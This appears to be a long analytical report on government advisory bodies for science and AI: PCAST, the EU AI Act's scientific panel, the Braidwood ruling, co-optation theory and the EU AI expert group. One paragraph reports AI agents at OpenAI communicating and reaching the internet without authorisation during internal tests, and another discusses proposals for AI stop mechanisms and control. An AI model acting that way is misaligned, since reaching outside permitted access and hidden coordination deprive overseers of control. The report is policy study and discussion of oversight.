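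Garwin had a good defence. He was a part-time adviser, Congress was about to vote on public money, and the White House was misdescribing his panel's findings. But no president will ask for a frank opinion from someone who may argue the opposite side in Congress the following week. Both points seem right, and together they expose the main weakness in the case for closeness. Confidentiality makes advice franker, but it also lets the president misreport it, and an adviser who publicly corrects the record destroys the trust that gave him access.

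After his re-election Nixon accepted the resignations of PSAC's members. In January 1973 he announced that he would also abolish the White House science office, saying this would slim down the White House staff. Many scientists thought the real reason was the testimony about the airliner and missile defence, and it probably played some part. Congress restored the science office by statute in 1976, but presidents still create their advisory council by executive order and can let it lapse after two years.

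### Advisers as a counterweight to career staff

Eisenhower used PSAC to check what his own departments told him about a test ban. Later presidents have routinely used outside advisers in the same way, according to *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020). Political appointees arrive at an agency knowing less than its career staff, who may dislike the new president's plans. An outside committee gives the appointees a second source of expertise. Feinstein and Hemel call such committees a "shallow state" because their membership changes with the party in power, unlike the "deep state" of permanent officials.

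If they are right, committee members should share the president's politics, and agencies should use committees most when their career staff do not. Feinstein and Hemel tested the first prediction using the campaign donations of more than 1,000 randomly selected committee members over 21 years and four administrations. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, even though FACA requires fair balance. Members' views tracked the party in the White House rather than the current Congress or the one that created the committee.

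To test the second prediction, they compared the creation, funding and activity of committees at 16 cabinet-level agencies with estimates of the political leanings of each agency's civil servants. Republican appointees were more likely to convene policy committees at agencies with more liberal career staff, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and Democratic appointees at agencies with more conservative staff, such as the Pentagon.

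They also followed four committees in detail. The appointees prevailed over the objections of career staff in two cases, involving a Pentagon committee on women in the armed services under Clinton and a committee on childhood lead poisoning under George W. Bush. Under Obama, career staff at the immigration enforcement agency defeated a committee's attempt to reform family detention centres. The fourth case, on air pollution under Trump, was unresolved when they wrote.

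Donations are a rough measure of experts' views, since experts who give money to candidates may be more partisan than colleagues who don't. Experts may also be more willing to serve a president they support, which could explain some of the pattern. And an agency with a new agenda may need experts with different knowledge. Even if these explanations are right, the committees don't look politically neutral.

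The findings help explain why closeness brings influence, because officials are more inclined to believe people they chose. But that influence is less valuable, since an adviser picked for sharing the president's outlook may give him more support than information. Feinstein and Hemel suggest that a judge could treat agreement between a committee and the career staff as a strong sign that the agency's decision is reasonable. By the same logic, a committee's agreement with the president who picked it should count for rather little.

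### The council of March 2026

Trump re-established PCAST by executive order on 23 January 2025, in the first days of his second term (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). More than a year later, a group of members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of the council's membership or progress, and asked the White House for a formal report on its plans (Foushee, 2026).

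On 25 March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members, listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*. Twelve were current or former business executives or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Two others ran nuclear fission and fusion companies. The only university scientist was John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

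Earlier councils had a different makeup. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* reports that 19 of the 28 members of President Biden's council were academic researchers, as were seven of the 13 in Trump's first term. Companies had always had seats, but these usually went to heads of research or chief technology officers rather than chief executives, as Taylor (2026) points out in *White House Announces PCAST Members*.

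There is a serious argument for the new membership. Much of the most advanced work in AI now happens inside companies, and Huang and Su know things that professors can't easily find out, such as what the next generation of chips will cost and how much electricity a planned data centre will need. Executives can also carry out some of what they recommend, and a president is likely to listen to them. Some of the executives also have scientific training. Su and the heads of the two nuclear companies have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

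The objection is that many PCAST members would gain or lose a great deal from the policies they advise on. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips whose export the government restricts, Meta and Google build AI models it might regulate, and Oracle rents out the computing power to run such models. PCAST members serve as special government employees, and *Public advocates, private advisors* reports that each receives a waiver for financial conflicts, on the ground that the government's need for their services outweighs the risk.

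The waivers are not new, but now almost nobody on the council is there to contradict the executives. On Biden's council, a chip maker who argued for looser export rules would have faced a majority of academics. The academics had their own interests, notably in research funding, but few had a stake in selling chips. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* notes that the executive order asks for "diverse perspectives and expertise". But the 13 appointees come closer to the pattern that Feinstein and Hemel found, especially as they include several of Trump's biggest political supporters in the industry, according to SEJ's *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*.

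These particular people also probably didn't need a council to reach the president. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that the list left out Elon Musk, OpenAI's leadership and Microsoft, among others. Yet a photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* shows Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, along with Zuckerberg, Huang and Su. If closeness is valuable because it brings a president information he would otherwise miss, the seats would be more useful to him if they went to people without such access. In the council's favour, FACA requires it to open its full meetings and publish its reports, requirements that don't apply to a lunch.

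In March the White House promised more members, up to a total of 24, and details of a first meeting "in the near future". The council's best-documented assignment came on 15 October 2026, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, held its first official meeting and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure; biological threats and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. No new laws or rules came up at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*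 (Stan, 2026).

Conditions are close to ideal for an adviser, because officials want an answer, have a deadline, and asked before settling their policy. But on the third subject, people who run or own AI companies will advise on how far the government should hold AI companies to account. In the past, staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, have largely prepared PCAST's reports, with subcommittees doing most of the work. This could dilute the members' influence, though they still approve the final text. The president can also dismiss members at will, and his administration has dismissed the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. The task force's 120 days run until mid-February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the government will act on the council's recommendations.

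## The case for giving advice legal force

President Nixon could reject Richard Garwin's advice on the supersonic airliner with almost no consequences, but he could not overrule Congress, which controlled the funding. People who want advice to have legal force see this as the usual pattern. A minister weighs the trouble of following advice against the trouble of refusing it. She often accepts small recommendations because they are easy to follow. When advice conflicts with an expensive programme she has promised voters, following it would hurt her politically, and a panel that has only its arguments can't make refusal equally damaging. Such a panel might have most of its recommendations accepted but lose nearly every important dispute.

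Some leaders listen to scientific advice without being required to, as Eisenhower did with his science committee on a nuclear test ban. But he wanted a second opinion, and legal force is meant for decision makers who don't want one.

It also comes in degrees:

- Publication lets outsiders read the advice, so a government can't misdescribe it as easily as the Nixon White House did. The minister can still say nothing.
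- A duty to respond takes away the option of silence, and gives opponents reasons that they can check.
- A formal alert starts a procedure at a body that does have power, such as a regulator. The advisers don't control the result, but they influence what the regulator looks at.
- Required consultation makes a decision unlawful if officials take it without asking the advisers first.
- A veto lets the advisers stop the decision. Ethics boards at American universities can block research on human subjects, for example, and Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post.

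Publication and a duty to respond work through embarrassment, so they do little when nobody is paying attention. Required consultation has a different weakness, because officials can't act if the committee can't meet. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended a cut in the number of vaccines that the US government routinely recommends for children, partly because officials had bypassed their vaccine committee. He also suspended 13 of the committee's members, and it had still not met by October (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government's lawyers object that the ruling leaves officials' authority "conditioned on a committee that cannot convene" (Woodward and Zorn, 2026, *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*).

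### A model of biased advice

The argument so far assumes that the minister understands the advice and dislikes it, but she may instead not know whether to believe it. Economists have a precise account of that problem, which gives a separate reason for transferring power to advisers.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on a vaccine stockpile. The right amount, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, measured in billions of pounds. Only her adviser knows s. He cares about pandemics a little more than she does, so he wants her to spend s + b, where b is his bias. Each has a loss equal to the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount they wanted. Both know b.

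If b = 0.1, the adviser always wants £100 million more than the minister would. If the minister believed exact figures, an adviser who knew that the right amount was £500 million would report £600 million. She would expect this and subtract £100 million, which would give him a reason to add more. The adviser therefore cannot credibly report an exact figure, though he can credibly send a vague message.

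At b = 0.1 the adviser can credibly send two messages, "low" when s is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above 0.3. The minister spends the midpoint of the range she is told, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the adviser knows that s is exactly 0.3, he wants her to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. He prefers the low amount if s is any lower and the high amount if it is any higher, so he has no reason to lie. The low message covers the narrower range, which fits the intuition that a call for modest spending is more informative when it comes from someone who usually wants to spend.

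A third message would not be credible. The adviser will be honest at every boundary only if each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would therefore need a total width of at least 1.2, but only 1 is available.

If the minister knows only that s lies in a range of width w and spends the middle amount, her average squared error is w²/12. With no advice, the range is the whole scale, so her expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. The two messages split the scale into ranges of width 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces her expected loss to 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or 0.031. If she instead hands the decision to the adviser, he always spends 0.1 more than she would want, so her loss is 0.1², or 0.010. That is about a third of her loss when she hears his advice and decides herself.

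The table repeats the calculation for other biases, assuming the most informative set of messages that can be credible.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Credible messages | Minister's loss if she decides after advice | Her loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | none | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | none | 0.083 | 0.090 |

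Once the adviser's bias, b, reaches 0.25, nothing he says is credible, and the minister might as well decide alone. Letting him decide is still slightly better for her until b reaches about 0.29, above which his bias does more damage than her lack of information.

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein showed that a decision maker should delegate a decision rather than take advice on it, as long as the conflict of interest is small compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto over the delegate usually makes her worse off, unless their interests conflict sharply. A delegate who fears a veto shapes his proposals to avoid it, so some of his information is lost, as it is when he only gives advice.

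Giving an adviser limited power can work better than giving him none or full control. Suppose the minister lets an adviser with a bias of 0.3 choose any amount up to a cap of 0.7. He still overspends when s is low, but the cap restrains him when s is high, and her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 if she ignores him and 0.090 if she lets him choose without a cap. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed restricted delegation of this kind in the 1970s. This result suggests that a minister may benefit from giving a narrow power to an adviser who is too biased for his advice to be useful.

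The model omits several things that make ordinary advice more useful than the table suggests. Its two players meet only once, whereas a real adviser who exaggerates may lose his reputation and his next appointment. The model's adviser can only make assertions, but a real one can often show trial results or test data. If the minister knows he has them, she can learn something from his refusal to produce them. A real minister can also consult several advisers. If one wants more spending and another wants less, they can expose each other's exaggerations, which is a reason to put opponents on the same panel.

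A bigger gap in the model is that it assumes a right amount exists and that the minister wants to find it. Nixon's difficulty with Garwin's report was not uncertainty about whether to believe it. When a minister's aims differ from the public's, she has no reason to give power away, and somebody else, usually a legislature, has to impose the limit on her. The model therefore makes a good case for delegation by honest people who lack information. The more common complaint is that politicians bury advice they understand, and the evidence for giving advice legal force in those cases has to come from real institutions.

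### Britain's duty to respond

The advice of Britain's Climate Change Committee, a panel of scientists and economists, carries one of the strongest duties to respond. The Climate Change Act 2008, which created the committee, imposes two duties on the government.

The first duty concerns carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions over five years. Ministers propose each budget about 12 years before it starts, and Parliament votes on it. Before proposing one, ministers must obtain the committee's advice and take it into account. If they choose a different level than it recommends, they must publish their reasons. The second duty requires ministers to respond by the autumn to the committee's report to Parliament each summer on the government's progress.

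Governments have a very good record on the first duty. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments set the first six budgets, which cover 2008 to 2037, at or close to the level the committee recommended. In May 2019 the committee recommended a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and this became law before the end of June.

The second has done much less. In July 2024 the committee reported that credible plans covered only a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. It had advised against any net expansion of airports until the country had a system for managing their total capacity, but governments of both main parties kept supporting new runways. In September 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, although the committee had pressed for faster action for years.

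The difference probably comes from what ministers have to explain. A carbon budget is a single number, so any departure from the advice is obvious, and most of the burden of accepting it falls on later governments. An annual report contains long lists of recommendations about boilers, farms and power lines. A department can answer each with a paragraph about what it is already doing, which satisfies the law without changing anything.

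Unlike the annual reports, the budgets bind the government once Parliament has approved them, and campaigners can take the government to court. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful. The judges were enforcing Parliament's limits rather than the committee's advice, but the committee had supplied the figures for those limits.

The Act does not deserve all the credit for this. For most of the period the main parties agreed about the goal, so ministers may have accepted budgets that they would have chosen anyway. That agreement has since broken down, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. A duty to respond also does not protect the body that gives the advice. Ministers appoint the committee's members and fund it, and after its chairman left in June 2023 they took about two years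 to install a permanent successor. But the duty does make getting rid of inconvenient advice slower and more public, because a government has to repeal a law when it could once have ignored a report.

### The EU's power to raise an alert

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set up a scientific panel of independent experts and gave it a way to start an investigation. The panel supports the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

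The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's most closely regulated category, models with "systemic risk". The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, test the model, and require the company to reduce the risk. In a serious case it can restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

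Everything after the alert is at the Commission's discretion. It "may" use these powers, so it can decline because it thinks the panel is wrong or because acting would be politically awkward. Still, an alert would be hard to ignore entirely. If the model later caused serious harm, officials would have to explain why they did nothing after a reasoned warning from their own experts.

The Commission chooses the panel's members after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. When it called for applicants in June 2025, it planned a panel of up to 60 experts serving renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of companies that provide AI systems, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of their interests. These rules protect the panel well from company influence but less well from the influence of the Commission, which decides whether to appoint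 and reappoint the people who may one day tell it that it has missed something.

The panel also can't demand a company's files. It can ask the Commission to request them, but only if it shows that it needs them. In practice, its members will often depend on published research, leaks and whatever the AI Office passes on.

The alert power is too new to judge. The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so by December alerts had been able to lead to compulsory measures for only four months. The British committee's influence took years to show. The panel's first serious test will probably be a warning about a popular model from a company the Commission would rather not confront.

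### Power brings supervision

The main objection to giving a panel's advice legal force is that people will try harder to control the panel. They have no need to capture a panel they can ignore, but when its conclusions are binding, everyone affected has a reason to care who sits on it and who can overrule it. In the United States, those are also questions of constitutional law.

The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers "Officers of the United States", which the courts understand as people who hold a continuing position and exercise significant government authority. The president must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who must have a superior. These rules don't apply to a panel that only gives advice. If a panel's decisions bind people, its members may count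 as officers, and somebody accountable to the president must be able to supervise them.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) shows how demanding this can be. Arthrex, a medical device company, had lost a patent dispute before a board of administrative patent judges. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed these judges, and no official above them could overturn their rulings. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that such unreviewable power was incompatible with their status as inferior officers. It let them keep their jobs and most of their authority but gave the Senate-confirmed director of the patent office the power to review their decisions.

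Four years later the Court applied similar reasoning to a panel of medical experts. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteers from outside government who grade screening tests, preventive drugs and other services. Until 2010 its grades were only advice. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover any service with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient. The law also requires the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

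Braidwood Management, a Texas company whose owner objected on religious grounds to covering HIV-prevention drugs, joined others in challenging the arrangement. They argued that the Task Force's members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), the government first replied that the members were only employees and that Congress had attached legal consequences to their grades, much as regulations often incorporate technical standards from private organisations. The government dropped that argument on appeal.

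The appeals court sided with the challengers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*, the appeals court reasoned that members could not be free from political pressure while working under a political superior. That is a natural reading of "independent", and it would have threatened the whole system of free coverage.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025), the Court held that the members are inferior officers whom the health secretary properly appoints and supervises. He can remove them at will. The Court also explained that he has at least a year before a recommendation binds insurers, during which he can block it. Members may therefore reach their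 own conclusions, but the secretary can decide whether those conclusions have legal force.

So the Task Force kept its legal power because a politician could control it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed its next meeting within two weeks of the ruling. Critics of binding advice see this as the predictable result. A defender could answer that the Task Force is still better off than before 2010. Back then, a secretary who disliked its advice could let it have no effect, whereas now he has to intervene to stop insurers from paying for a service that experts recommend. Having to intervene matters because officials are busy and blocking a cancer test is unpopular.

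*Braidwood* also leaves unclear whether Congress could give a panel binding authority and protect its members from dismissal, while letting a department head overrule them. Harvard Law Review's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* points out that the Court did not explain how the power to remove members relates to the power to reverse their decisions. *Arthrex* suggests that this arrangement could be lawful, since the patent judges had some protection against dismissal.

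This constitutional objection applies mainly to binding power. Publication, a duty to respond and an alert all leave the decision to an official, so they don't turn advisers into officers. Even required consultation leaves the final choice with the government, although it can delay that choice a great deal.

### Does Braidwood change the status of the vaccine committee?

A further problem comes from a footnote in *Braidwood*, where the Court remarked that the Task Force had "ceased to be an advisory committee" in 2010, when its recommendations became binding. The government's vaccine committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, looks rather similar because its recommendations also affect what insurers must cover. If it too had stopped being advisory, FACA and its requirement of balanced membership would no longer apply. Much of the 2026 lawsuit over the committee depends on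 that requirement.

The judge in that case, on his own initiative, ordered both sides to explain whether FACA still covered the committee (Murphy, 2026, *Electronic Order*). Both agreed that it did, though they disputed almost everything else.

Writing for the government, Shumate, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared the Task Force with the vaccine committee in *Defendants’ Response to the Court’s February 27, 2026, Order*. A Task Force recommendation binds insurers unless the health secretary blocks it, while a vaccine recommendation has no legal effect until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts it. Congress explicitly exempted the Task Force from FACA but did not exempt the vaccine committee. A statute also requires the Task Force to exist, whereas the committee exists under the secretary's general authority to appoint advisers.

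The medical groups that had sued gave much the same answer in a brief attached to *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026). They added that the committee's charter, which Kennedy had recently renewed, states that FACA governs the committee. They also argued that FACA covers a body whose work is primarily advisory, even if one of its functions has legal consequences.

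The government's agreement is slightly surprising, because disagreeing could have defeated the complaint about balance. But the government would then have had to tell the court that the committee had binding power, which would have been awkward for an administration that claimed it could change the vaccine schedule without consulting the committee. Murphy proceeded on the basis that FACA applied.

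Both sides drew a sensible line between advising and deciding, though some of the committee's work is uncomfortably close to it. Federal law requires the health secretary to use the list that the committee establishes when he buys vaccines for the Vaccines for Children programme, and does not mention adoption of that list by the CDC director. If a future challenger argued that the committee itself makes this decision, the distinction would be harder to defend. The *Braidwood* footnotes also show that the secretary could turn much of the Task Force's power back into advice without asking Congress. He could issue a rule under which its recommendations take effect only after he adopts them, as vaccine recommendations do after the CDC director's approval.

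### A body that can only expose silence

If giving a body power leads others to try to control it, one response is to give it no power except to make refusals public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a body for AI. The paper calls on every company that builds advanced AI systems, and the investors, governments and businesses that fund or use them, to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it proceed? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

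An answer would count only if it contained a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. An organisation that had never tested a stop could say so instead. The proposed body would have five to seven members. It would publish each answer, judge whether it met these four requirements, and keep a register of who had not replied. It would not inspect models or certify them as safe.

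The model for this is Sweden's Council on Legislation, a group of senior judges who say publicly, before parliament votes, whether a bill is legally sound. They can't stop the bill, but if the government goes ahead, the public can see their criticism. The comparison makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is, because the Swedish council has a place in the constitution and parliament reads its opinions just before voting. The AI body would have no such audience unless investors and customers chose to care about its register.

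Its protections are unusually strong on paper. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A levy on participating companies and investors would fund it, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. No company or fund under judgement could have a seat. A private body with no binding power can have all these protections, but an American panel with binding authority probably couldn't after *Braidwood*, because it would need a superior.

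The weakness is that the body would judge only whether a reply was complete and checkable, so a company with poor safeguards could pass. The company might name an executive, give a date and a figure, and admit that it had never tested a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count that as an answer. They think candour is a useful start, and they expect that most companies will otherwise publish fluent statements that nobody can check.

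They acknowledge that this is not control, which they define as requiring someone who can prevent or interrupt a dangerous action in time. Warning, auditing and publishing are not enough, they say. At a later stage, they want independent supervisors inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, with authority to stop a short list of actions, including starting very large training runs and releasing models above a stated level of capability. A contract would give the supervisors this authority first. Legislation would follow, because a company could withdraw from a contract just when a stop became expensive.

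An incident in 2026 shows why Rosenbacke and colleagues want people inside AI companies. They report that engineers at OpenAI noticed in May that AI agents in the company's internal training and tests were communicating and reaching the internet without authorisation. The engineers understood the wider significance only after an audit in July. A body that updated its judgements every six months would have had little chance of catching this sooner, though it could issue emergency statements once somebody reported an incident.

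Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they could benefit if companies adopt the idea. They also propose that the body dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund takes part.

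## The case that advisory bodies mainly serve those who appoint them

The three views so far assume that an organisation appoints experts for their advice, and they differ over how to make that advice honest, timely or hard to refuse. A more sceptical view is that the organisation also benefits from the appointment itself. A minister under attack over a new technology needs to show that she is doing something, and she wants her critics to wait. Announcing a panel of respected experts achieves both before the panel has given any advice. She then has little reason to give the panel power, data or awkward questions, or to agree to the better rules that reformers ask for, because the panel already serves her purpose.

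### Selznick's theory of co-optation

The American sociologist Philip Selznick developed a theory that supports this suspicion in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). In the early 1940s he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and tried to improve farming in a poor region of the South. Its leaders said they worked through local institutions out of respect for democracy. Selznick concluded that doing so also helped the agency survive among people who might have opposed it. He called this co-optation, which he defined as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to avert threats to its stability or existence.

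Selznick used the term "formal co-optation" for giving outsiders seats and a share of the public responsibility but little control. The TVA's county associations of farmers, which helped distribute fertiliser, fit this description, as do many advisory panels.

Informal co-optation is a quieter bargain with people who could seriously harm the organisation. The TVA let the region's agricultural colleges run its farm programme. The colleges were allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The TVA gained defenders in Congress, but it also took its allies' side in disputes. It opposed federal agencies that helped poorer farmers and gave up a policy of keeping public ownership of wide strips of land around its reservoirs.

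Selznick's theory therefore predicts that an organisation will concede to outsiders about as much as their independent power forces it to, so outsiders don't always lose. A professor on a panel usually has very little of that power, while an industry association on the same panel may have a lot. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015) summarises a talk he gave fifty years after the book, in which he emphasised the danger that the organisation itself may let co-optation compromise too many of its worthwhile goals.

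### How to tell what the experts are for

Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, distinguished three uses of experts in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). A minister who appoints a panel on facial recognition may want to know how often the cameras make mistakes before she buys any, which is a problem-solving use. She may want a reputation for careful decisions, whatever the panel finds. Or she may have already ordered the cameras and want findings that support the purchase. *The return of the expert* (Boswell, 2020) applied the same distinctions to Britain's Covid press conferences, where ministers appeared between scientific advisers and assured the public that they were following the science.

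An organisation will nearly always say it wants to solve a problem, so its stated purpose is poor evidence of its actual purpose. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) proposed three things an outsider could look at instead.

| | Solving a problem | Gaining legitimacy | Backing a position already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts study | What officials need to know to get better results | Subjects only loosely tied to decisions | Points on which the organisation faces opposition |
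| Who takes an interest | The officials who make the policy | Few of those officials | Senior officials, for the findings that suit them |
| What the organisation publicises | Nothing in particular | The fact that it uses experts | Selected findings |

The last row implies that a government's loud praise for a panel is slight evidence against the panel's influence. Boswell (2014), in *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence*, points out that governments may say least about research that changed their policy, because they benefit from the better policy and not from crediting the research. The evidence is only slight because laws such as FACA require committees to publish, and almost every new body starts with an announcement of its members' credentials, as OpenAI's well-being council did in 2025. A better sign of influence is whether the people drafting the policy used the advice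 while they could still change the draft.

Boswell looked for these signs in the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research on immigration and asylum. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten and watched three meetings. One of the network's studies, on how countries received asylum seekers, came out after the relevant EU law had taken effect. Few officials in the department knew about the studies unless they helped to run the network, yet the Commission was printing "nice shiny looking brochures" about them for politicians. Boswell concluded that the network had mainly served to give the Commission legitimacy. From about 2004, however, officials chose topics closer to their planned proposals, some of them to make reluctant governments more receptive.

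She had picked a department likely to behave this way, because national governments were resisting its role and it rarely saw the effects of its own policies. The study shows that symbolic use exists and that an outsider can detect it, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### The EU's expert group on AI

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 were academics and 10 came from civil society, according to *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger's (2019) slides for a talk at the European Parliament. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count industry associations with the companies and get 26, half the group. Four members were ethics specialists. The chairman sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

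Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Members from industry then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document. Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the April 2019 guidelines, which describe such uses as "critical concerns".

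Metzinger called this ethics washing, which he defined as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best text in the world on the subject.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gave the fullest reply. Smuha had coordinated the group for the Commission, though she wrote in her own name. She argued that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so people who wanted binding rules were complaining to the wrong party. The group worked by consensus, so no interest could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and published a dissent, but nobody did. Under the guidelines, developers who can find no ethically acceptable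 trade-off should not proceed with a system in its existing form. Hasselbalch, a member of the group, thought the negotiation "actually a success" in *A human centric approach to AI*, but wanted more openness about how such groups choose their members and bargain over the text.

The point about consensus is weaker than it sounds, because the same rule that stops a faction from forcing a prohibition into the text also lets a faction hold out until the others remove one. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but with industry holding half the seats, Metzinger could not have counted on winning it.

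Academics, as well as industry, pressed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems intelligent enough to escape human control. It shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group. Smuha confirms that opinions on the most disputed points often did not depend on whether members came from industry, universities or civil society.

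In its second report, in June 2019, the group took a tougher line and asked the Commission to consider binding rules on traceability, audits and advance checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the report's overriding aim was to spread AI as fast as possible, but welcomed its call for a ban on mass scoring of citizens.

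Then, in February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper on possible AI regulation. Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that officials had drafted it without direct input from the group, whose members read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Judged by Boswell's signs, this is the most damaging episode in the group's history. The Commission had publicly welcomed the group's guidelines within weeks, which Smuha says rarely happens to an expert group's report, but it did not consult the group when writing the policy.

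If the story had stopped there, it would be a clear case of legitimising use. But in 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, and three of the four proposed red lines reappeared in the final law in some form:

- The Act bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
- It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as a search for a missing person.
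- Companies must generally make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so concealment is restricted, though not always forbidden.
- Autonomous weapons remain outside the Act, which does not cover military uses.

Some of the voluntary guidelines also became law. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b*, from an organisation whose founders had sat in the group, found that the Commission's proposal adopted many of the guidelines' requirements for high-risk systems but left out others, including privacy, explainability and non-discrimination. The Act's preamble still describes the group's seven principles as non-binding (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*).

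The European Commission now calls the group's work central to its approach, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The ban on scoring had many other supporters, including members of the European Parliament. The group probably helped by listing citizen scoring as a critical concern in guidelines that every member signed, including those from industry, but nobody can show that the Act would have looked different without it. The Act also addresses the subject that the group reduced to a footnote. Its rules on the most powerful general-purpose models cover systemic risks, and its preamble mentions problems in keeping such models under control.

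### New York's task force on automated decisions

New York City's task force replaced a much stronger proposal. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the City Council, introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of software they used to target policing, impose penalties or make other decisions about people. After officials and technology companies objected, the Council instead passed a law that set up a task force to study the matter. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced its members in May 2018. They included academics, advocates and city officials, and an official from his own office chaired the task force.

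The law gave the members no right to inspect anything. Agencies could withhold information that was proprietary or might interfere with policing, and they did not have to follow the recommendations. In April 2019 two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scientist Solon Barocas, told the Council that the city had still not given them information about the systems its agencies used. They doubted they could write useful rules for software they knew nothing about. City officials saw the group's task as designing general procedures, which they thought did not require a full inventory of systems.

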